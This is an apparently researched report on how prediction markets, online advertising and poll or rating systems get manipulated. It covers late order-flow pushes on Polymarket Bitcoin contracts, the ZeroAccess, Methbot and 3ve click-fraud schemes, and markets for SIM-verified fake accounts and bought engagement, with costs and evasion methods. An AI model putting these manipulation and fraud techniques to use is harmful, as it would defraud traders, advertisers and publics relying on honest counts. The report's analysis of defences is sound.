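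Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, so Dai, Jia and Yu could calculate each wallet's winnings. They label a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, the professionals who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

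The $8.2 million estimate ranges from $4.1 million to $10 million under other reasonable cut-offs for choosing the wallets. It also leaves out Polymarket's fees and the cost of pushing the price on Binance. Net order flow in the last ten seconds of a manipulated window averaged $1.7 million, and the 821 wallets together won about $5,100 per window. If their owners did all of the pushing, they would have made money as long as they lost less than about 30 basis points on the Bitcoin they traded. But Binance's public trade records don't identify the traders, so nobody has matched these wallets to the Binance orders.

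Selecting wallets by profit also makes some of the results less informative than they look. The biggest winners in any random tenth of the windows will have done much better there than elsewhere. Removing the winners leaves a group that lost money, because one Polymarket trader's gain is another's loss. Some of the 821 were probably lucky, and others may have guessed that somebody else would manipulate the outcome.

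Ordinary traders can also lose in a less obvious way. In the model that accompanies the data, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to move the price, so they raise their prices less in response. An honest late purchase is then less likely to lift Bitcoin back above its starting price. In the study's worked example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time.

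Winnings from any one window were small, but the 210 most successful wallets won often enough to make an average of about $27,000 each over eight weeks. Polymarket lists 288 of these contracts a day.

Nothing in the study shows that AI agents were involved. A simple script can place a large order at a set second, and the main expense is the loss on the Bitcoin, which cheaper labour doesn't reduce. An AI agent would also need the money to buy the Bitcoin.

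### Could it be hedging?

Hedging could also produce some of the same patterns. A market maker that has sold many Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases might push the price across the line without anyone intending to manipulate the result.

Dai, Jia and Yu reply that a market maker has almost nothing to hedge when a contract is nearly decided. If Up costs 95 cents with ten seconds left, a small change in the price of Bitcoin hardly affects the contract's value. Yet late order flow overturned the result in a third of those windows. Hedging could enlarge a push that had already brought the price back near the line, but it is unlikely to have started one.

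The timing doesn't fit hedging by market makers either. In windows with an upward push, their exposure grew steadily from the start, but net buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 of the 300 seconds. A market maker could wait until the end to hedge, so this argument is weaker on its own.

By the last ten seconds the market makers had sold about 1,350 more Up contracts than they had bought, which put roughly $1,400 at risk. The study treats this as decisive evidence against hedging, since nobody would buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin to avoid losing $1,400. Losing about eight basis points on the Bitcoin would cost as much as the contracts could. Hedging a tied contract seconds before settlement can in theory require an enormous position, because a tiny price change then decides whether the contract pays a dollar or nothing. Hedging may account for a little of the late trading in tied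 windows, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

### Settling on a 60-second average

Dai, Jia and Yu published the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 7 August Polymarket stopped using a single closing price and began settling the contract on a 30-second average, which it lengthened to 60 seconds a week later. With the 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as far as it would with a single closing price.

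The November version of the study compares the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. Before the change, order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was still 30% above the 2025 baseline. Afterwards it was 13% above, and the extra price movement had disappeared. The extra order flow had been 3.3 times as large in near-even windows as in others, but after the change it was no longer detectable in near-even windows.

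Large bursts of late trading still occurred, but they stopped changing results. The table shows how often the underdog won, by how confident traders were in the favourite. A "push" is a burst of late order flow toward the underdog that is large enough to meet the spring cut-off for a manipulated window.

| Traders' confidence in the favourite | Single price, normal windows | Single price, push toward underdog | 60-second average, normal windows | 60-second average, push toward underdog |
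|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–60% | 40.4% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 10.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The table shows confidence ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one. These times are sensible because each marks the start of the period that a late push could affect.

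Profits seem to follow the same pattern. The 921 wallets picked by the same criteria from the period before the change had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, but made only $8,000 after it. Part of that fall was predictable, because any group chosen for its past winnings includes lucky people whose luck doesn't last. It would help to know whether the 821 wallets from the spring kept winning into the summer, while the old rule still applied.

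A rough comparison with the period after the change suggests that luck accounts for a minority of what the 921 wallets won. When the researchers applied their selection rule to that period, measuring late trading over the whole last minute, it picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million of winnings. The windows involved moved no more money per dollar traded than normal ones, so these winnings probably reflect luck and general trading skill. They come to about a seventh of the earlier $7.4 million, although trading volume had also fallen by more than a third.

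The order-flow results are the better evidence because they don't depend on the choice of wallets. Press coverage is a more serious rival explanation, because it could have frightened manipulators away shortly before the rule changed. But it can't easily explain why the remaining bursts stopped working, which a longer average explains directly. Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute. Some order flow did move earlier, but the shift wasn't concentrated in the near-even windows, where manipulation would have been most profitable.

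### Moving only the price

Earlier research on manipulation in prediction markets is more reassuring. In a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), a manipulator who trades against the evidence gives well-informed traders more to win, which can make the price more accurate. Rhode and Strumpf (2008) found that documented attempts to move prices had only brief effects.

Rasooly and Rozzi point out that in historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, they ran a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where people mostly trade for reputation and for money they can give to charity. In each market, they either bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five points, or did nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

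The bets still had a visible effect after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of it, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more activity, or a market on the same question on another platform. A follow-up experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects lasted because five points is a small change, which leaves the price looking plausible. A much larger shift might not have lasted.

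Small shifts like these are also cheap. Manifold's automated market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and sets prices so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each and the event really has a 50% chance. Raising the price of Yes from 50% to 55% costs about 106 units of currency and buys 201 Yes shares, which will pay 100.5 units on average. The expected loss is only about 5 units, which somebody who wants a candidate to look more popular could easily afford.

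The simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* suggest that the size of such a distortion depends on how much of the market's money the biased trader controls and how wrong that trader's valuation is. In the simulations, distortions last longer when other traders learn slowly or follow the crowd. At each step, a trader keeps a fraction of their old valuation and takes the rest from a new, noisy signal about the election. If that fraction is 30%, the average in the model, less than 3% of an old valuation is left after three steps, compared with 73% if the fraction is 90%.

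All of this work assumes that the manipulator can't change the outcome. In the simulations, the market price doesn't affect public opinion, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices without trying to influence any of the events. Traders could therefore correct a false price without the risk they faced in Paris, where the reading itself changed.

The Bitcoin case shows that a quick correction offers little protection if it comes after settlement. Part of the distortion on Binance disappeared within ten seconds, faster than any correction in the Manifold experiment, but the Polymarket contract had already settled. A manipulator who holds a contract needs a false price to last only until settlement, whereas one who wants to mislead the public needs it to last for days.

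### Making contracts harder to push

Averaging is the remedy with the best evidence. To move a 60-second average as far as a single price, a manipulator must either push the price six times as far for the last ten seconds or hold it up for the whole minute while other people sell. Some exchanges had already taken similar precautions. According to Dai, Jia and Yu, the hourly event contracts of CME Group, a large American futures exchange, settle on an average over the final 30 seconds or minute. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 index settle on prices from the closing auction, which combines many people's orders.

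Giving a contract more time also helps limit manipulation, because the price usually drifts too far from its starting point for a small push to matter. In the study's model, buy and sell orders arrive one at a time, and a push can change the result only if buys and sells are almost balanced at the end. If 30% of orders come from informed traders, the chance of such a near balance falls from about 46% after two orders to 15% after ten and less than 0.1% after a hundred.

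Real data are consistent with the model. When Polymarket launched a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract in October 2025, order flow in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no reversal afterwards. But only 229 of these windows were near-even at the end, so the evidence on close finishes is thin. The model also assumes that the manipulator buys the contract at the start and hopes for a close finish. An agent watching many contracts could wait until one was nearly tied and buy then, so a longer horizon may protect less well than the model implies. The agent would still have to find sellers, and market makers were already withdrawing from near-even windows before the change in August.

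Using several data sources protects against manipulation only if a manipulator can't affect them all at once. Chainlink already combined prices from many exchanges, but traders who profit from price gaps keep those prices within a few basis points of one another, so a price change forced on Binance soon reached the other exchanges. Heating one thermometer has no effect on another several kilometres away, so if a contract had settled on the median of five Paris weather stations, a manipulator would have had to tamper with at least three.

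Position limits cap how much one trader can hold, which limits how much a manipulator can win. They used to be strict. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* notes that PredictIt, an older American platform, allowed only $3,500 per market as of 2025, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms with low limits.

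Even PredictIt's limit might not have stopped the Bitcoin manipulators. In windows with an upward push, the suspected wallets together held an average of about 8,800 more Up contracts than Down contracts at the close. At 50 cents a contract, two traders could have held that excess without either exceeding the $3,500 limit. A limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account, or a manipulator can open more accounts. American exchanges will soon have better information for enforcing such a limit. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) will require them to collect data on traders' identities under a rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027.

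American law also tries to keep vulnerable contracts off the market. Exchanges regulated by the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but they usually don't need the agency's approval in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that an exchange can certify a contract itself, with an analysis of how it settles and how well it resists manipulation. The exchange earns money from the contract, so it has a reason to be optimistic about that resistance.

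In March 2026 the agency's staff issued Advisory 26-08, which reminded exchanges of this duty. InGame, a gambling news site, reports that the advisory warned about sports contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group". According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*, it created no new obligations. On the same day the CFTC asked the public more than 150 questions about prediction markets. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Seeks Input on Prediction Markets as Staff Signal Heightened Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the CFTC asked how it should decide whether a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation. In June it proposed rules on a separate matter, the review of contracts that may be against the public interest. Markets Media's *CFTC Consults on Proposed Rules for Event Contracts* says that further rules may follow.

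The warning about small groups makes sense for a single pitch in a baseball game, but it would not cover the five-minute Bitcoin contract. So many people trade Bitcoin that no small group controls its price over a day or even an hour, but the contract was vulnerable because it settled on the price at one instant. Exchanges could test for this weakness by comparing the estimated cost of changing the settlement value at the last moment with the total that all holders of one side stand to win. The test should include all holders because one manipulator may control many of the accounts.

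## Click fraud, where acting has long been almost free

Online advertising has coped with huge numbers of nearly free manipulation attempts for about two decades, and AI agents may bring the same problem to prediction markets. A simple script can load a web page and click on an ad. If the cost of acting were the main obstacle to manipulation, false clicks would have made online advertising worthless long ago. Some fraudsters made millions, but the industry survived, mostly because getting paid for a false click is much harder than making one.

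### From a click to a payout

Publishers, the websites and apps that carry ads, usually get them from an ad network such as Google's. The advertiser pays for each click under pay-per-click, and each time the ad appears on a screen under pay-per-view. A dishonest publisher can fake clicks or views to collect more revenue. A business can also click on a competitor's ads to use up the competitor's budget, though it gains only indirectly.

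*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes how advertisers' money reaches publishers. The ad network's server records the click and sends the visitor on to the advertiser's site. If the visitor then buys something or signs up, which advertisers call a conversion, the advertiser's page reports that to the network too. The network charges the advertiser, typically keeps 30% and pays the publisher 70%. That publisher is often a middleman who got the visitor from a smaller publisher and passes on a smaller share. Pearce and colleagues found chains that ran through as many as 13 web domains, and the network may never learn who is at the end of the chain.

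The profit from a scheme is

clicks × pay per click × share that passes the filters − running costs

where pay per click means what the fraudster receives. ZeroAccess, a network of infected computers (a botnet), made about a million false clicks a day on Pearce and colleagues' estimate, at a price to advertisers of 10 to 30 cents each. A publisher's 70% share of 10 cents is 7 cents. If every click passed the filters and no middleman took a cut, a million clicks would bring in $70,000 a day before running costs.

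If only one click in a hundred passed the filter, the daily takings from a million clicks would fall to $700. Suppose a script makes those clicks for a thousandth of a cent each, or $10 in total. The fraudster would still make $690 a day, whereas an AI agent that spent one cent on each click would lose $9,300. The filter makes each paid click cost a hundred times as much as an attempted one, but for the script that is still only a tenth of a cent. Filtering alone is therefore a weak deterrent against the cheapest attempts.

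### ZeroAccess, Methbot and 3ve

ZeroAccess had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers by August 2013. Its software clicked on ads in hidden windows and redirected people who clicked on search results to advertisers' sites. On 5 December 2013 Microsoft and Europol took down the servers that controlled the clicking. Traffic from the sellers who depended on ZeroAccess collapsed at once, which let Pearce and colleagues identify 54 of them at one large ad network. Those sellers had been supplying more than 100,000 clicks a day.

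The jump from 100,000 to a million involves two guesses. Pearce and colleagues doubled the figure to allow for sellers that were too small or too mixed to classify. They then multiplied by five, because only 367 of the 1,766 ad links they obtained from the botnet's servers went through that network. At 10 cents a click, a million clicks a day cost advertisers $100,000 a day, or about $3 million a month. Sophos, a security company, had separately estimated up to $2.7 million a month. Spread across 1.9 million computers, $100,000 a day is about five cents per computer.

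ZeroAccess's operators had some of the clicking running again within hours of the takedown, then stopped it the next day with a software update containing the words "WHITE FLAG". They resumed in March 2014. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* describes a much smaller return after six months of silence.

American prosecutors pursued the people behind two later schemes that sold views of ads no human saw. Aleksandr Zhukov ran Methbot from rented servers and leased more than 765,000 internet addresses to make the servers look like home computers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*. Sergey Ovsyannikov, who gave Methbot technical help, led a larger scheme called 3ve that used infected computers. The same office describes 3ve's takings in *United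 States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*.

| | ZeroAccess | Methbot | 3ve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Click fraud from 2011 | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
| Machines | 1.9 million infected computers | More than 2,000 rented servers | More than 1.7 million infected computers |
| Cost to advertisers | About $100,000 a day (estimate) | More than $7 million in total | More than $29 million in total |
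| Average per day | About $100,000 | About $8,500 | About $28,000 |
| End | Takedown in December 2013, later revivals | Ten years in prison for Zhukov | Two men sentenced, a third still at large in 2022 |

Some accounts of Methbot give far larger sums. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reports sales of $3 million to $5 million a day, which would exceed the prosecutors' $7 million figure within three days. The prosecutors' figure is more reliable because it is based on what companies paid, and their release gives no daily figure.

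Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million. If that was after expenses, the servers, addresses and staff cost him at most about a third of what he took in. Much of that spending was on disguise. By 2014, according to Pearce and colleagues, ad networks could easily detect standalone scripts and people hired to click. Clicking was still almost free, but fraudsters now needed machines that looked like many separate customers.

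Those whom police caught faced severe penalties. Zhukov had to forfeit $3.8 million, less than he had made, so the prison sentence was most of the deterrent. The authorities recovered $15.1 million from 3ve, about half of what advertisers had paid. But five of the eight defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. Police did not arrest Zhukov until almost two years after Methbot stopped.

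### What stood between the click and the money

Ad networks can refuse to charge for a suspicious click. They can also pay less for clicks from a suspicious publisher, which Google calls smart-pricing. Pearce and colleagues illustrate it with two publishers who each send 100 real visitors, of whom 10 buy something. One publisher adds 100 false clicks, which lowers its conversion rate from 10% to 5%, and the network halves its price per click. That publisher then receives half price for 200 clicks, the same total that the honest publisher receives for 100, so the false clicks earn it nothing.

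Smart-pricing is less exact in practice. Sellers who relied on ZeroAccess had conversion rates as low as a third of normal, so the network discounted their clicks, but advertisers still paid 10 to 30 cents for each one. ZeroAccess had diverted real people to advertisers' sites, and some of them might have bought something, but too few did to avoid the discount.

Refunds and delayed payment give a network more time to catch fraud. According to Google's *Invalid clicks*, advertisers get a credit "where appropriate and possible" if Google detects false clicks after billing them. Publishers also wait for their money, and MonetizeMore warns that they can lose everything not yet paid out (Rijo, 2026, *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*). MonetizeMore benefits from publishers' worry because it sells a product that checks their traffic, but the threat of losing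 unpaid revenue would matter to a fraudster too.

A hypothetical example shows why delaying payment is so effective. If a network catches 5% of a publisher's false clicks and doesn't pay for them, the publisher keeps 95% of the earnings. Suppose instead that the network pays only at the end of a 30-day month and has a 5% chance each day of closing the publisher's account, which forfeits all unpaid earnings, including those from false clicks the filters missed. The account's chance of surviving the month is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the publisher can expect to collect only about a fifth of the first month's earnings.

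The money also has to end up in an account that the fraudster controls, even if the clicks come from a million computers. Zhukov moved the proceeds through banks in six countries, and Ovsyannikov sent some to Switzerland, where the authorities later seized them. Money flowing to one owner links computers that otherwise look unrelated.

Long chains of middlemen weaken that link. Pearce and colleagues note that nobody in the advertising business can see who gets paid what for a given click. Middlemen mix false traffic with real traffic before reselling it, and each earns a cut, so they have little reason to identify the source. Well-known publishers are deterred from fraud by the risk to their reputation, since they would lose business if a network expelled them. Obscure publishers have less to lose and may be able to rejoin the network through another middleman. An AI agent that can replace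 a closed account would be in a similar position, unless the authorities could reach its principal.

Prediction markets lack some of these safeguards. In the Paris case, Polymarket didn't cancel the suspect contracts, and investigators struggled to identify the winning accounts. An exchange could imitate the ad networks by holding back large winnings for a few weeks on contracts that are easy to manipulate, although honest winners would have to wait too. Smart-pricing is harder to copy, because an advertiser can compare a publisher's clicks with later sales and pay less if few lead to sales, but a trader who loses because of a false temperature reading can't reduce the loss afterward.

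Advertising also offered fraudsters far more money than most event contracts do. Online advertising in the US brought in over $20 billion in the first half of 2013, so ZeroAccess could keep clicking without using up the supply of ads. A manipulator in a thin prediction market runs out of sellers after one good bet. Click fraud is therefore good evidence that low costs don't guarantee a profit, but it provides little evidence of how well limited winnings deter people.

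### How many clicks are false?

No academic or official estimate of the share of false clicks appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. The industry measures invalid traffic, a wider category that includes accidental clicks. *Education brands bidding on rival names face 9.3% invalid clicks, Lunio finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that invalid traffic on education ads rose from 4.08% in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.42% in the second quarter of 2026. The rate was 9.3% for ads that colleges and other education companies placed on searches for a competitor's name. Competitors clicking to drain one another's budgets might explain part of the difference, but the rate doesn't show who clicked. Lunio sells protection against invalid clicks, so it has an incentive to find many of them.

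An advertiser spending $5 million would lose about $271,000 if 5.42% of its clicks were invalid and it paid the average price for each. The real loss is probably smaller, because networks remove some invalid clicks before billing. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* that Google has begun showing advertisers its estimate of what they saved and the credits they received after billing. Google can only count the invalid clicks it detects, and it earns money from clicks it accepts as valid, so it has an incentive to report fewer invalid clicks, whereas Lunio has an incentive to report more.

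Estimates of the money involved vary even more. For 2017, Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* gives a range of $6.5 billion to $65 billion, or 3% to 31% of the $209 billion spent worldwide. Methbot and 3ve together cost advertisers about $36 million over four years, so either most ad fraud went unprosecuted, the estimates are far too high, or both.

Estimates of click fraud differ partly because they define it differently. The Media Rating Council, which sets American standards for measuring audiences, avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent, as it explains in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). A search engine's robot that loads an ad while indexing a page is invalid traffic, even though nobody intends to steal anything. A firm that counts every automated view will report a much larger number than a prosecutor who has to prove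 a scheme. Some estimates also count clicks while others count money, and a click that the network refuses to bill is included only in estimates that count clicks.

Even researchers with a network's own records have trouble telling false traffic from real. Pearce and colleagues found many traffic sellers whose clicks fell unusually sharply at the hour of the ZeroAccess takedown. But they also found many sharp falls between two ordinary days, since clicks drop when advertisers run out of money or end their campaigns. As a result, they classified only 54 sellers with confidence, and their total depends heavily on a tenfold extrapolation.

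### Who paid for it

Click fraud was contained in that it never made advertising unprofitable for most buyers. ZeroAccess, which was one of the largest botnets in existence, cost advertisers $100,000 a day, or roughly a tenth of a percent of American online advertising revenue. But the industry never eliminated fraud, and advertisers and networks also adjusted their prices to allow for it.

Suppose a shop earns an average of $1 from each genuine click, and one click in ten is false. The shop breaks even at 90 cents a click, so if it knows the fraud rate and bids accordingly, it loses nothing on average. The loss falls instead on honest publishers, who receive a share of 90 cents rather than of $1 unless the network can tell that their traffic is better. Smart-pricing can also shift the loss to honest publishers when a middleman mixes their traffic with that of dishonest ones, since the lower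 price applies to all of it.

Advertisers still lose when they underestimate the amount of fraud, or when a new scheme produces traffic that looks better than usual. The companies that paid for 3ve's invisible ads lost money this way, and prosecutors say the scheme also diverted money from the real publishers whose sites it imitated. If a network refunds an advertiser after paying the publisher, it has to recover the money or absorb the loss.

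When traders in prediction markets demand a better price because they expect manipulation, they similarly pass part of the cost on to honest traders.

### AI agents as customers

Until recently, an ad network could treat most automated clicks as worthless. AI browsing agents complicate this, because an agent asked to book a hotel may click on an ad while doing so. Google defines an invalid click as one made without "genuine interest" in the business, and its examples include clicks from automated tools. The booking agent's click is automated, but the person using the agent may be a real customer.

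In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) tested four agents on a mock hotel-booking site. They gave each agent ten requests, such as a romantic holiday or a hotel in Paris, and ran each request ten times. The site showed a banner ad and a sponsored hotel among the ordinary listings. Stöckl and Nitu then repeated the test on three of the agents, using a banner whose text was part of an image. The table gives the number of clicks in each set of 100 runs.

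| Agent | Text banner: banner clicks | Text banner: sponsored clicks | Image banner: banner clicks | Image banner: sponsored clicks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| OpenAI Operator | 47 | 20 | – | – |

Most of these clicks led to a booking. With the text banner, GPT-4o completed 56 bookings from 59 banner clicks and Claude completed 51 from 59. Many automated clicks on the mock site were therefore the kind a hotel would gladly pay for. The request still influenced what the agents chose despite the ads. When asked for something cheap, they chose the same €139 hotel at least 90% of the time.

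These numbers don't predict how often agents click on real ads. The banner promoted a romantic hotel in Paris, which suited many of the requests, and the study tested models available in early 2025. Clicks also depend heavily on page design. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked a page's subscribe button in all ten runs and never clicked the image banners beside it. Agents began clicking on a banner only when it contained a real button in the page's code. How often an honest agent clicks on ads may therefore depend as much on a publisher's layout as on what its user wants.

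The industry hasn't settled how to count such clicks. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, puts AI agents' interactions with ads into the existing categories of invalid traffic. Zagorski, in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, argues for separating fraudulent bots from trusted agents that act for real people. The Media Rating Council acknowledged in *MRC Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) that it still needs to write more requirements for new uses of AI. Until it does, two firms could report different rates of invalid traffic for the same visits only because they classify AI agents differently.

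Telling agents from people is also difficult. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks* relays a software company's warning that visits from OpenAI's AI browser look the same as human visits. A controlled study, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), partly supports this. The researchers had people and seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught one of the seven agents, while the researchers' own system caught all seven from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. But detecting an agent doesn't reveal whether it is working for a customer or a fraudster.

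AI agents offer fraudsters little for plain false clicks, because a script does the same job for less. They could be more useful against smart-pricing, which relies on false visitors not converting. An agent can fill in a newsletter form, so an advertiser that counts free sign-ups as conversions may overpay for worthless traffic. A purchase is harder to fake profitably, since someone has to pay for the goods.

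## What fake accounts cost

Someone rigging an online poll, like a fraudster faking clicks, has to look like many different people. Polls, ratings, trending lists and cryptocurrency token giveaways all depend on counting people, but the organisers count accounts and assume each belongs to a different person. Anyone who can buy accounts cheaply can therefore cheaply change the result, and with it the outcome of any event contract that settles on it.

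In a poll, a candidate who trails by 5,000 votes needs 5,001 fake accounts, which would cost about $500 at 10 cents each. An average rating takes slightly more arithmetic. If a product has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is v, then raising the average to a target t takes

k = n(t − m) / (v − t)

new ratings at the maximum. An app with 200 ratings averaging 4.0 stars would need 200 five-star ratings to reach 4.5. Dragging it down to 3.5 would take only 40 one-star ratings, because one star is much further from the average than five. At 10 cents an account, the promotion costs $20 and the sabotage costs $4. If the platform deletes half of the accounts before they count, both costs double.

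### Phone numbers and verification codes

Online platforms commonly verify new users by texting a code to their phone number. Vendors get round this check by keeping thousands of SIM cards in racks of equipment and selling the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) introduced the best source of price data, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries and updates daily. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers found 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at a time to calculate prices.

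In the year to July 2025, a verification code for a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Prices also varied by platform, with global averages of about $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

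A working account can cost more than the listed price because some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms block virtual numbers, which are sold in bulk to businesses, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

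In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect the increases came from influence campaigns buying codes. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so an account posing as a local voter needs a local number. Few Facebook users would notice where an account was registered. Japan's expensive numbers therefore offer little protection on a platform that hides an account's country. X recently began showing users where an account is based, but many vendors sell ways around such labels.

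In October 2025 European police shut down one of these suppliers in a Europol-supported operation called SIMCARTEL. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests. The Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* reports that officers seized 1,200 SIM-box devices and 40,000 SIM cards. Customers could use numbers from more than 80 countries to register with over 160 online services. Investigators estimate that customers created about 50 million accounts, or 1,250 for each seized card, although the operators had probably replaced many cards over the years. Because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, the cost of the card per account is tiny.

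### Accounts, likes and followers

Buyers who don't want to register accounts can buy existing ones, or pay for likes and comments from accounts that someone else controls. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tests this market regularly. In the latest round, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, set up 28 accounts, published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them between September and November 2025. They spent €252 and received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 fake accounts, at about a quarter of a euro cent per action. They give almost the same total, €251, for a separate test with paid ads, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

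| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok without explaining the difference. An Instagram account cost less than the average verification code, probably because sellers get codes from the cheapest countries, reuse phone numbers or sell accounts that won't last.

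Platforms removed about half of the fake accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024, but this often left engagement counts unchanged. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all of the accounts but left up 70% of their engagement. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement. About three quarters of the purchased engagement arrived within 72 hours, so a contract that settled on engagement counts that week could pay out long before the platform finished removing the fake activity.

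The sellers are also difficult to find through their payments. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could fully trace only four of the ten cryptocurrency payments in the test, because the others passed through services that mix many customers' money. One address belonging to an apparently Russian seller had received 681 payments in 26 months, worth about $265,000 in total, or less than $400 each. The seller probably used other addresses too.

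### When platforms tightened their checks

Two older studies examined how tighter checks affected prices. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without one, so even a check that merchants could easily pass raised the price by 56%. Phone verification raised prices more. The same merchants advertised Facebook accounts for $0.10 without it and for $0.45 to $1.50 with it.

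Twitter then used the study's methods to disable 95% of the accounts that these merchants had registered, including unsold ones. The merchants barely raised their prices, but 90% of the accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards were suspended on arrival. At 4 cents per account, each working account would have cost 40 cents. List prices can fail to reflect the effect of a crackdown, at least until customers start demanding refunds.

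The following year's study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, tracked a 30% to 40% drop in the price of phone-verified Google accounts after merchants found a way around the phone check. A free texting service gave a new phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs. Merchants used that number to claim five numbers from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, and registered five Google accounts with each, so one puzzle yielded 25 "phone-verified" accounts. In January 2014 Google blocked the numbers obtained this way and limited other internet phone numbers to one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level.

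The same study lists what the ingredients of a fake account cost:

| Item | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| CAPTCHAs solved by people | $0.70 |
| Email accounts from Mail.ru or Yahoo | $5–8 |
| SIM cards | $140–420 |
| Codes from people who rent out their phone numbers | About $200 |
| Finished phone-verified Google accounts | $85–500 |

Some finished accounts cost less than a SIM card because merchants used the same number several times.

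These prices are the clearest evidence that identity rules affect the price of a fake account more than labour does. Merchants who paid people to solve the puzzles spent less than a tenth of a cent per account, so an AI agent that solved them for free would hardly have changed the price. A Japanese code also costs about 49 times as much as a British one, though it takes no more work to enter.

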